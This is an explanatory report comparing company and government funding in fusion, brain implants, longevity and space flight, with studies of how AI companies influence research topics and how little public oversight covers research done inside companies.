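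The Debrief reported in 2025 that fewer than 100 people worldwide had received a brain-computer interface. According to Neurotech Reports (2025), Neuralink had far fewer implanted users that June than Blackrock Neurotech, which makes the Utah electrodes. Synchron, which threads its device into the brain through a blood vessel, has had ten people in its trials. The company grew out of research at the University of Melbourne that DARPA and the Australian government supported.

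These counts don't measure how well the devices work or how close they are to sale. In November 2025 Neuralink was still running an early feasibility study and needed a larger, pivotal trial before it could seek approval (Contrary Research).

Neuralink has a clearer lead in funding. It has raised about $1.3 billion in total, nearly four times as much as Synchron. *Neuralink expands brain-computer interface trial to 21 participants worldwide* (2026) reports that the company raised $650 million in June 2025 alone. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which covers brain research well beyond implants, received $402 million for all of 2024.

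Meta paid for research at the University of California, San Francisco, on decoding speech from brain signals. But in 2021 it gave up its plan for a headset that would let people type by thinking and turned to a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. The university's team continued its research and reported a faster speech decoder in 2023.

### Longevity research

Longevity companies want to slow or reverse ageing instead of treating one disease of old age at a time. Many work on reprogramming, which resets adult cells to a younger state. Shinya Yamanaka discovered the basic method at Kyoto University in 2006 with Japanese public funding. The US National Institute on Aging (NIA) funded another leading result, a 2009 study in which the drug rapamycin extended the lives of male mice by about 9% and female mice by about 14%, even though treatment began late in life.

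Private commitments are large by the standards of biology:

- **Altos Labs** started in 2022 with $3 billion from investors, reportedly including Jeff Bezos, and recruited several leading academic scientists.
- **Calico** is part of Alphabet. Since 2014, Calico and the drug company AbbVie have committed up to $3.5 billion to joint research.
- **Retro Biosciences** started with $180 million from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

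The NIA's budget is about $4.5 billion a year, more than Altos started with, but most of it doesn't go to the biology of ageing. The US government spends about $3.9 billion a year on research on Alzheimer's and other dementias, much of it through the NIA, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *$100 Million Increase for Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026). The NIA's division for the basic biology of ageing receives a few hundred million dollars.

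If Altos spent its $3 billion over ten years, it would spend $300 million a year, about as much as that division. Private funding may match or exceed American public funding in this narrow area. The government is also starting to pay for tools that companies need. The president's 2027 budget request includes $25 million for biomarkers of ageing, such as blood tests that could show whether a treatment is working (AFAR's *President’s FY2027 Budget request includes $25 million for NIA to support Biomarkers*).

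Altos and Calico account for nearly all the money on the list above, but no company has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people. One of Calico's most advanced drugs failed in a trial for motor neurone disease in 2025. Life Biosciences, a much smaller company that grew out of Harvard research, received US permission in January 2026 for a first human trial of partial reprogramming, in patients with eye disease.

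### NASA and the rise of SpaceX

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and paid for its first years. In 2006 NASA agreed to help it develop the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo capsule. NASA eventually paid $396 million in instalments, each only after SpaceX completed an agreed milestone, and SpaceX put in a similar amount. SpaceX also used earlier public research. For example, Dragon's heat shield is based on a material NASA developed.

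NASA's contracts also kept SpaceX in business. In December 2008, when the company was close to running out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. In 2014 NASA added $2.6 billion for carrying astronauts, and in 2021 it added $2.9 billion for a Moon lander. These contracts paid for much of the development as well as the flights, whereas Microsoft and Google will pay fusion companies only for the electricity they deliver.

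NASA seems to have got good value. It estimated in 2011 that Falcon 9 would have cost about $4 billion to develop with NASA's traditional approach, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial one. SpaceX spent about $300 million.

SpaceX carried out about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. That share alone adds about 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, enough to put the launch market well above the threshold for high concentration. But NASA, with a budget of about $25 billion a year, still pays for most American planetary probes and space telescopes, which companies have little commercial reason to fund.

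### SpaceX after its merger with xAI

SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. The US government accounted for a fifth of the combined company's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The government's share was about $3.7 billion, and if nearly all of it came from rockets and satellites, it made up about 24% of those two businesses' revenue.

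The merger has changed what SpaceX spends money on. The figures for 2025 come from Tunguz (2026), a venture investor's analysis of the company's prospectus.

| Business | Revenue | Operating margin | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink satellite internet | $11.4 billion | +39% | $4.2 billion |
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | −16% | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including the social network X | $3.2 billion | −199% | $12.7 billion |

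AI accounted for 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, or $7.72 billion of $10.1 billion (Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*). Anthropic has agreed to pay about $15 billion a year to rent SpaceX's computers, nearly four times what the rocket business earned in 2025. SpaceX, the world's leading rocket company, is therefore also a frontier AI company, and may soon earn more from computing than from launches.

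SpaceX told investors that it might prioritise its plans for data centres in orbit over new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. This could affect NASA, which helped to create this cheap supplier but doesn't control its priorities.

Large technology firms have smaller roles in space flight. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, and Amazon is building a satellite network to compete with Starlink. Blue Origin, a rocket company that competes with SpaceX, belongs to Bezos personally, not to Amazon.

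### The four fields compared

| Field | Main funder of the early science | Who does the work now | Who has the leading results | Where private money is concentrated | Large technology firms' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Governments | Public laboratories and a growing number of companies | Public laboratories | Five American companies, with about 58% of reported funding | Customers and minority investors |
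| Brain implants | Governments | Universities, hospitals and start-ups | Universities for decoding speech; Neuralink for recent growth in patients | Neuralink | Very small since Meta gave up its headset |
| Longevity | Governments | Universities and a few well-funded companies | Public and university research in animals; nobody in humans | Altos and Calico | Alphabet owns Calico |
| Space flight | Governments | Companies build rockets; public agencies lead most science missions | SpaceX for launches; public agencies for exploration | SpaceX | Google is an investor; Amazon builds satellites |

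Only rocket launching is clearly both led by companies and concentrated in a few of them, at least in the United States. Large technology firms do not lead in any of the four fields, though Calico is the nearest thing to an exception.

### A few companies or a few backers?

Some wealthy people have backed companies in several of these fields. Musk controls SpaceX and co-founded Neuralink. Altman put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021, funded Retro and co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface start-up in which OpenAI has also invested. Bezos owns Blue Origin and has invested in Synchron, the fusion company General Fusion and, reportedly, Altos. Gates has backed Commonwealth and Synchron through his investment funds.

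A field can have many companies but few backers. Suppose four fields have ten companies each and all forty companies are the same size. Each company has 2.5% of the total, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for companies is 40 × 2.5² = 250. If four people each fund ten of the companies, the index for backers is 4 × 25² = 2,500. Conversely, a single company with a hundred equal investors would score 10,000 by company and 100 by backer.

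Commonwealth is closer to the second case, because its investors range from technology companies to large funds. Helion is closer to the first. Altman's $375 million is about a quarter of everything Helion has raised, but less than 3% of all reported private fusion funding. Nobody appears to have added up these investments across all four fields, and many investors don't disclose how much they contribute, so the true index for backers is unknown.

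If one company fails, its competitors can hire its staff and continue the work, but if a backer loses interest or wealth, companies in several fields may run short of money at the same time. Many backers' fortunes also depend on technology shares, so a fall in the stock market could reduce funding for fusion, longevity and brain implants together.

A controlling owner can also be unusually patient, as at Meta. Musk is to have 85% of the votes at SpaceX and will receive another billion shares if the company establishes a colony of a million people on Mars, a goal so distant that few ordinary shareholders would set it.

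### Are scientists moving to moonshot companies?

An article in Science Times argues that many of the most capable scientists in fusion, synthetic biology and robotics have left universities and national laboratories for companies with moonshot projects. Its figures on hiring and pay cover only AI. For the other fields, it names companies, including the fusion company Commonwealth and the de-extinction company Colossal Biosciences, but gives no figures for how many scientists moved.

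The 16,000 jobs at fusion companies also don't show whether the public laboratories have shrunk. Some of the people in those jobs came from the laboratories, but others may be new graduates or engineers from carmakers and aerospace companies.

Scientists may also move to companies because governments cut public programs. The Department of Energy stopped funding Alcator C-Mod before its researchers founded Commonwealth. Nearly 4,000 NASA employees agreed to leave in 2025 as the government cut staff, and some probably joined space companies while others retired. Public funding decisions would explain both sets of departures at least as well as the appeal of an ambitious project.

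To test the claim of a general migration, researchers would need to follow scientists in each field from job to job, as Akcigit and colleagues did for AI, and count moves in both directions. They would also need to check whether universities and public laboratories replaced the people who left. Until someone does this for fusion, brain implants, longevity and space flight, the evidence for the claim comes from AI and a few well-known companies.

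## How companies influence which questions are studied

Companies decide what their own researchers study. They can also influence other researchers by hiring them, paying for university projects, supplying the software and tests that a field uses, and setting the terms on which outsiders can use their models and data. AI papers with company authors cover a narrower range of topics than other AI papers and receive about twice as many citations. But most of the evidence that companies influence other researchers is correlational, and companies may be backing subjects that researchers already considered promising.

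### Telling influence from selection

Suppose a company gives grants to 50 of 100 academics. Before the grants, 80% of the recipients and 30% of the others worked on language models. Two years later, the shares are 90% and 40%. Recipients are still far more likely to study language models, but the share rose by 10 percentage points in both groups. Comparing the changes, as Miserocchi and colleagues did for conference authors, therefore gives an estimate of zero for the grants' effect.

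The company chose people who already shared its interests. If 48 recipients had ended up studying language models, the estimated effect would have been 6 points. Even that estimate could be misleading, because the company might have picked academics who were about to change subject anyway. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would largely solve this problem.

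This kind of comparison can also miss influence. If the company released a useful free tool that moved both groups equally towards language models, comparing the groups would not reveal the tool's effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare research areas where the tool was useful with areas where it wasn't.

### The range of topics in AI research

A field benefits from a range of methods because nobody knows in advance which will work best. Researchers introduced many of the ideas behind modern neural networks between the 1950s and the 1980s, but lacked the data and computing power to use them on a large scale until the 2010s.

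In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested whether the range of AI research topics was shrinking. They started with 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted online by August 2020, often before peer review. They picked out the AI papers and used software to group words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. This produced 750 topics, and they discarded 193 that were too common or too vague.

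They then measured diversity in several ways. One was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, applied to topics instead of organisations. Another, the Rao-Stirling index, also takes account of how different the topics are:

diversity = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose two fields each divide their work equally between two topics, so both score 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the distance between topics is 0.1 in the first field and 0.9 in the second, the first field's Rao-Stirling diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 and the second's is 0.225.

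By both measures, the diversity of AI research rose sharply after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Companies' share of AI research nearly doubled over roughly the same decade, so at first diversity and company involvement rose together.

Papers involving companies were nevertheless less diverse than other papers. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so the larger number of academic papers could not explain the difference.

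The difference is less certain when organisations are compared individually. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, allowing for the year and the number of papers. Companies had lower diversity in eight of the nine simplest versions of this analysis, but only two of those differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the least diverse research, as did Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies. They may have taken up companies' interests, or companies may have sought out universities that already shared them.

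Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, online advertising and making better use of graphics chips. Academics wrote relatively more about medical scans, epidemics, the legal and ethical effects of AI, and driverless vehicles. Companies were already spending billions of dollars to develop driverless vehicles, so published papers can be a poor guide to what companies work on.

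Companies accounted for only about a tenth of participation in AI research, so their own papers could not have narrowed the field much. They could have had a large effect only if other researchers followed them, and there is some sign that this could happen. Papers involving companies averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers, and still had about twice as many after allowing for year, topic and number of institutions. Sixty per cent of the papers involving companies also had a university co-author.

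Klinger and colleagues describe these results as correlations and do not claim that companies caused academics to change topics. Their data also end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the results do not cover the later rush into language models.

*The Complementary Contributions of Academia and Industry to AI Research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 25 years of papers from company, academic and mixed teams. All-company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and to produce the best models of their time. Purely academic teams were several times as likely to write unconventional papers. Mixed teams had the most impact overall but were less novel than academic ones. These differences remained after allowing for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, but the workplace may not have caused them, since people who enjoy unconventional research may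 prefer to stay at universities.

### The values in influential papers

Researchers also choose what counts as a good result. To study this, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). Half the papers were from 2008 and 2009, and half were from 2018 and 2019. The team read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality that the writers presented as desirable.

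Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of papers. Generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) appeared in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent did not mention any social need the research might serve, and 98% did not mention possible harm.

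Some of these values sound neutral but involve a choice. Researchers usually measure performance by averaging over all cases. If a system is right for 95% of 900 people in a majority and for 50% of 100 people in a minority, its average accuracy is 90.5%, which hides how badly it serves the minority. Efficiency usually meant training larger models or using more data. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued using few resources.

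Between the two periods, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 24% to 55%. The share with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47%, and including funding ties brought it to 66%. Birhane and colleagues argue that the dominant values tend to favour organisations that already have the most data and computing power.

The rise in company ties doesn't show that companies introduced these values. Academics also want their methods to perform well, and a paper about a faster algorithm may not need to discuss society. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the values in company and university papers on the same topic in the same year, or in one group's papers before and after it received company money. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the measurement of values to other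 parts of computer science but leaves their relationship to funding for future work.

The coding also required judgement. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained, though they largely agreed on which values were most common. The figures on harm are out of date because in 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

### Hiring and the AlphaFold team

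A company influences research topics most directly by hiring researchers, because it can tell employees what to work on. To measure the wider effect on a field, a study would compare how recruits' topics changed when they joined a company with how topics changed among similar academics who moved between universities. It would also check whether the recruits' former colleagues and students changed topics.

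Existing comparisons are better at measuring how much recruits publish than what they study. Miserocchi and colleagues found that recruits' output of papers fell more outside AI than within it, which suggests some change of topic. But the recruits may have planned to concentrate on AI before a company hired them.

Google DeepMind, for example, redirected researchers to protein structure prediction when it started the AlphaFold project in 2018. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which can save biologists months or years of laboratory work. Its leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

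In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises the report, most of the original authors had moved to other projects, including Gemini (Google's main family of AI models), enzyme design, fusion and genomics. Some had joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left Google DeepMind altogether.

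Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the Financial Times that the laboratory had spent nine years organising its research around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. It now also builds general systems that use Gemini to help scientists. Before leaving for Anthropic, Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved to a Google group that was trying to catch up with competitors in AI coding.

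Outside scientists were not alarmed when DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded the main competition for predicting protein structures, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that the decision was unsurprising because DeepMind had achieved its goal. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School said she would have done the same. A DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still available, and other groups have developed their own versions.

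A university team might therefore also have moved on. Some of the researchers went to work on a coding product, which has little to do with proteins, and this is a stronger sign of commercial influence. Important biological questions also remain, including how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean, who left Google to found Discovery Loop, told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

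Companies can also try to stop employees from publishing work that criticises their products. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, worked with academics on a paper about the risks of large language models, and Google objected to it. Klinger and colleagues say the dispute led Google to dismiss both of them. Google said Gebru had resigned and Mitchell had broken its security policies. The paper was still published, but other employees may have decided to avoid the subject. Counts of published papers would miss any research they chose not to start.

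### Company grants to academics

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues found that about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged only other funders, mostly public or nonprofit. They also compared which fields these papers cited and how old the cited work was.

| | Company funding | Other funding | No stated funding |
|---|---|---|---|
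| Papers, 2018–2022 | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Share of citations going to ten fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Average age of cited work | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

Gnewuch and colleagues conclude that company-funded research draws on a narrower range of fields and favours recent work. The differences are small, with about three months between the highest and lowest average ages of cited work. The comparison uses the ten fields that company-funded papers cited most, which makes those papers look more concentrated than they would if each group of papers had its own list.

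They also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But company funding doesn't seem to produce unusually closed groups of researchers, since papers with other funding, and those with none, favoured their own group even more.

Companies also don't seem to direct their grants very heavily towards particular subfields. They funded 11% of language papers, barely more than the 10% they funded across all subfields. Language research accounted for 31% of company-funded papers mainly because there were so many papers on language.

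These are all correlations. They also leave out much of the support companies give, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and may not list free access to models or computing power. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties could make authors more cautious about criticising companies, but they may also arise because companies seek advice from leading ethics experts.

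A grant that pays for an existing project makes that project easier to finish. It changes the direction of research only if the academic would otherwise have studied something else, or if others change their plans in the hope of winning the next grant. The most useful evidence of whether this happens would be the companies' own records of who applied, what they proposed and which applications were narrowly rejected.

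### Shared tools and benchmarks

Free software can influence what researchers study without anyone giving them instructions. PyTorch, which Meta developed, and Google's TensorFlow automate much of the routine work of building and training neural networks. If a researcher can test a neural-network idea in two weeks with these tools, but would need six months to build tools for a different approach, the researcher could test 13 neural-network ideas in the same six months. If each idea has a 5% chance of working, the expected number of successes is 0.65. The other approach would have an expected 0.25 successes even if its chance of working were 25%.

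As more people use a tool, more people improve it and teach it to students, which makes it more attractive. Klinger and colleagues compare this with the QWERTY keyboard, which became hard to replace once people had learned it. Such effects are sometimes unintended. For example, neural networks benefited greatly from graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games.

A surge in the use of PyTorch is weak evidence that PyTorch influenced what researchers studied, because neural networks were already producing impressive results. A better test would compare methods that PyTorch suddenly made much easier with similar methods that it didn't make easier. If researchers moved towards the easier methods before those methods had produced better results, PyTorch probably influenced their choice. Companies can give up control of a tool, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred PyTorch to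 a foundation backed by several companies.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, can influence a field in a similar way. They make progress easy to measure, which helps a paper get published. Nur Ahmed told Eastwood that if companies' benchmarks prevail, postdocs are more likely to follow companies' lead than to think about problems differently. Birhane and colleagues note that researchers reuse datasets for years or decades, even when these are a poor match for real situations.

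Academic benchmarks can also influence what companies study. One of the best-known corporate research projects, DeepMind's work on protein folding, took its question from academic biology. DeepMind chose the problem partly because Moult's competition offered a clear test of success. Teams in the competition predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released.

To show that a benchmark had changed a field's direction, researchers would need to find that people moved into its subject from neighbouring ones soon after its release, but not into similar subjects without a new benchmark. They would also need to rule out a shared cause of both the benchmark and the move, such as a new algorithm that made the subject easier to study.

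### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have recently argued about whether AI companies are turning their subject into a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners said that companies' race to solve famous problems was harming mathematics. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a stand-in for the understanding mathematicians really want.

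About six weeks later, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how tightly waves can concentrate. The proof, which the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), also settles two other central problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and human mathematicians had solved its three-dimensional case only the year before.

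OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and had translated it into Lean by the next day. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before, so readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture.

Mathematicians had considered local smoothing important for decades, partly because so much else would follow from it, so OpenAI's choice of the problem is poor evidence that the company changed what they care about. But companies may favour problems that are famous, precisely stated and easy for a computer to check. Developing a new theory or finding a clearer explanation of an old result can matter just as much to mathematicians, but neither produces an obvious moment of success.

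The strongest argument for the medallists' view is that people may stop working on a problem once a machine has solved it, even if nobody understands why the answer is true. But a correct proof also gives mathematicians something definite to study, and they can spend their time explaining and using it instead of searching for it. The outcome depends partly on whether universities and journals reward explanations as much as first proofs.

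AI may also affect who becomes a mathematician. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey doesn't measure their reaction to those results or to the local smoothing proof.

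Worried people may have been more likely to take part, and those who expect to leave may not do so. The survey also covers careers rather than research topics. Young mathematicians who expect AI to solve the best-known problems might move to less precisely defined questions or give up research altogether.

AI tools have spread quickly in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI by late November. Many mathematicians may be using AI on questions they had already chosen, so this figure does not show whether companies are changing which questions are studied. Researchers could investigate this by comparing new PhD topics in areas where AI companies are active with those in areas where they are not active.

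### Access to models and data

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that independent tests require access to large technology companies' systems, but that these companies have little reason to help potential competitors. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that closed models make it harder for universities to reproduce or challenge results that depend on those models. Neither paper measures how many projects researchers have dropped.

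Access is easier to study than the other routes because companies often change the terms of access on a known date. If researchers abandon a subject soon after a company withdraws its data, while work on similar subjects continues as before, the company's decision is the likely cause. In 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ended free access to its data for academics, and many cancelled or changed projects that relied on it.

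Lack of access may also help explain gaps in research on AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work they can do before releasing a model, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. They paid less attention to bias and other problems that appear once people are using it. Few of the papers studied risks in areas such as healthcare, finance and misinformation.

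This pattern is also a correlation, and companies may consider testing before release more urgent. But outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because the companies hold most of the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to such data.

Companies can loosen their terms of access, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. When DeepMind announced the model in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website that restricted which molecules they could model. Many complained that they couldn't check or build on the work. Six months later, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the model's weights. Outside groups have also built similar systems, which makes it harder for DeepMind to steer research by changing its terms.

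### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Researchers who use a company's model may also worry about what happens to the ideas they type into it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes, but its function was still unknown in early October.

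Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. The team had shared that work with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested.

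Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude could not have learned about the enzymes from the Copenhagen team's conversations. Two groups searching similar DNA databases can also make the same discovery independently, as has often happened in science.

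Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the instructions it gave the agents and a dated record of their search. If the instructions were general, the agents probably found the system largely on their own. If they pointed towards a particular family of enzymes, human judgement played a larger part, although the instructions alone wouldn't show where the idea came from.

The dispute could influence research even if Anthropic did nothing wrong. Scientists who fear losing credit may keep their most original ideas away from commercial models and so work more slowly than colleagues who use them freely. Some might avoid topics that AI companies are likely to study themselves. It is unclear from one dispute how common such decisions are, but the possibility makes the terms for using a model more important when its supplier also does research in the same field.

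### What companies contribute and how governments steer

Company influence can make research better. PyTorch lets a small university group use methods that once required a team of engineers. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which biologists have used in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. OpenAI's proof gives mathematicians a result that many had wanted for decades. Neil Thompson, one of Ahmed's co-authors, told Eastwood that companies' ability to do AI research better was not "something to vilify", because it also leads to cheaper and better products.

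Some of the diversity that companies reduce may not be worth keeping. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that academics may stick with older methods out of habit, or because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones. If so, a company that persuades them to change is improving the field. But it can be hard to tell whether a neglected method is a dead end or, like early neural networks, decades ahead of the hardware it needs.

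Governments also steer research, and not always well. Early military demand favoured light-water nuclear reactors, and Klinger and colleagues cite an economist's argument that this left civilian power stations with a less suitable design. Public funders have the same incentive as companies to back whatever looks most successful now, and federal agencies set their own priorities. In AI, they also fund more projects than companies do, at least through grants. It therefore makes more sense to compare companies' choices of topics with those of public agencies than with research that nobody influences.

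Taufer and colleagues argue that only governments can support a broad range of ideas with no obvious commercial use. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, whose university members would benefit from more public money, but their main example is a good one. The US National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, long before the method was commercially important. By the late 2010s, it appeared more often in companies' AI papers than in other AI papers.

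## Public oversight of research inside companies

The public can usually see more of a research project when a government grant pays for it than when a company does. Companies that develop brain implants, fusion machines or rockets need official permission before the most dangerous steps. In the United States, AI companies need no permission to train a model or use it internally, and outsiders know little about unreleased models beyond what the companies choose to share.

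### Starting and stopping a project

Suppose a university scientist and a company scientist have the same idea for training AI models. The university scientist applies to the US National Science Foundation, which asks other researchers to judge the proposal. If the foundation funds it, it publishes the scientist's name, the amount and a summary. Anyone can request the full proposal under the Freedom of Information Act, although the foundation can withhold confidential business information.

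A company scientist needs only a manager's approval. The public sees neither the proposal nor the budget and may never learn that the project existed. Teller, for example, would not name a project that X had ended after more than two years.

Grant review is only partly open. The foundation keeps reviewers' names and rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell which ideas it turned down.

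Governments can also stop the projects they pay for. In 2025 the US government terminated thousands of research grants, many because it objected to their subject. How this power is used depends on who is in office, and officials can use it for political as well as scientific reasons. They cannot stop a project that a company funds itself unless the project breaks a law or needs a permit.

### Ethics boards

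Federal rules require an ethics board to review most government-funded research on people. The rules generally don't apply to a company that spends its own money, unless it is testing something like a drug or medical device. In 2012 Facebook changed which posts appeared in the news feeds of about 689,000 users, to find out whether moods spread between people online. It did not ask those users for specific consent. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had collected the data and Cornell's researchers had seen only the results. The public learned of the experiment when the researchers published it in 2014.

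Extending these rules to companies would still leave out much AI research. Ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, but an experiment that tests whether a model can break into computers may have no participants, so even a university could run it without an ethics review.

### Publication and trade secrets

US agencies now expect grant holders to make their papers free to read as soon as journals publish them. A company can keep its results as trade secrets, which the law protects if the company takes reasonable steps to hide them and they are valuable because competitors don't know them. A trade secret can last indefinitely, unlike a patent, which expires and requires the owner to describe the invention.

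Secrecy also affects what employees can report. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. But a dangerous experiment may be legal, so the 2016 law may not protect employees who warn the public about one.

AI developers have become more secretive about how they build their models. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, the programs that turn data into a finished model, and only four came with open-source training code. In 2020, models without training code and models with open-source training code were about equally common.

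Stanford HAI's 2026 index also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their data, computing power, testing and users. Some of the drop may come from the addition of new companies and revisions to the questions. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score shows that a company can sell AI and still disclose a great deal, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure because it does not compete to build the most capable models.

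Without access to a model's training data, outsiders can't tell whether a test's questions were in it. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 100-question test, but 50 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It then got only 30 of the other 50 right, so its score on unfamiliar questions is 60%.

If a company announces that a new training method makes its model safer but doesn't release the code, nobody else can repeat the training with and without the method to check. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model improved sharply because of a better idea or more chips when the company doesn't disclose how much computing power it used.

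### Permission in other fields

Several of the technologies covered earlier need permission at a specific step, whoever pays for the research. The table gives the main American rules.

| Field | Step that needs permission | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | Testing in people, and later sale | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with an ethics board for trials |
| Fusion | Using radioactive fuel | Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state agency |
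| Rockets | Launch and re-entry | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Driverless taxis in California | Testing on public roads, and carrying passengers | Two state agencies |
| AI models | None for training or internal use | Nobody |

These regulators do stop companies. SpaceX's first full Starship rocket blew up in April 2023 after scattering debris around its launch site. The FAA grounded Starship during its investigation and listed 63 corrective actions, and the rocket did not fly again until November. California's suspension of Cruise's permits had a more lasting effect, since General Motors later gave up the taxi service.

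A regulator can stop a project without telling the public much about it. Reuters reported in 2023 that the FDA had rejected Neuralink's first request for a human trial, partly because it was concerned about the battery and about wires moving inside the brain. The FDA had not announced the rejection, and Reuters learned of it from current and former Neuralink employees.

Rules can also be lighter where the danger is smaller. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like nuclear power stations, because a fusion machine can't have a runaway chain reaction.

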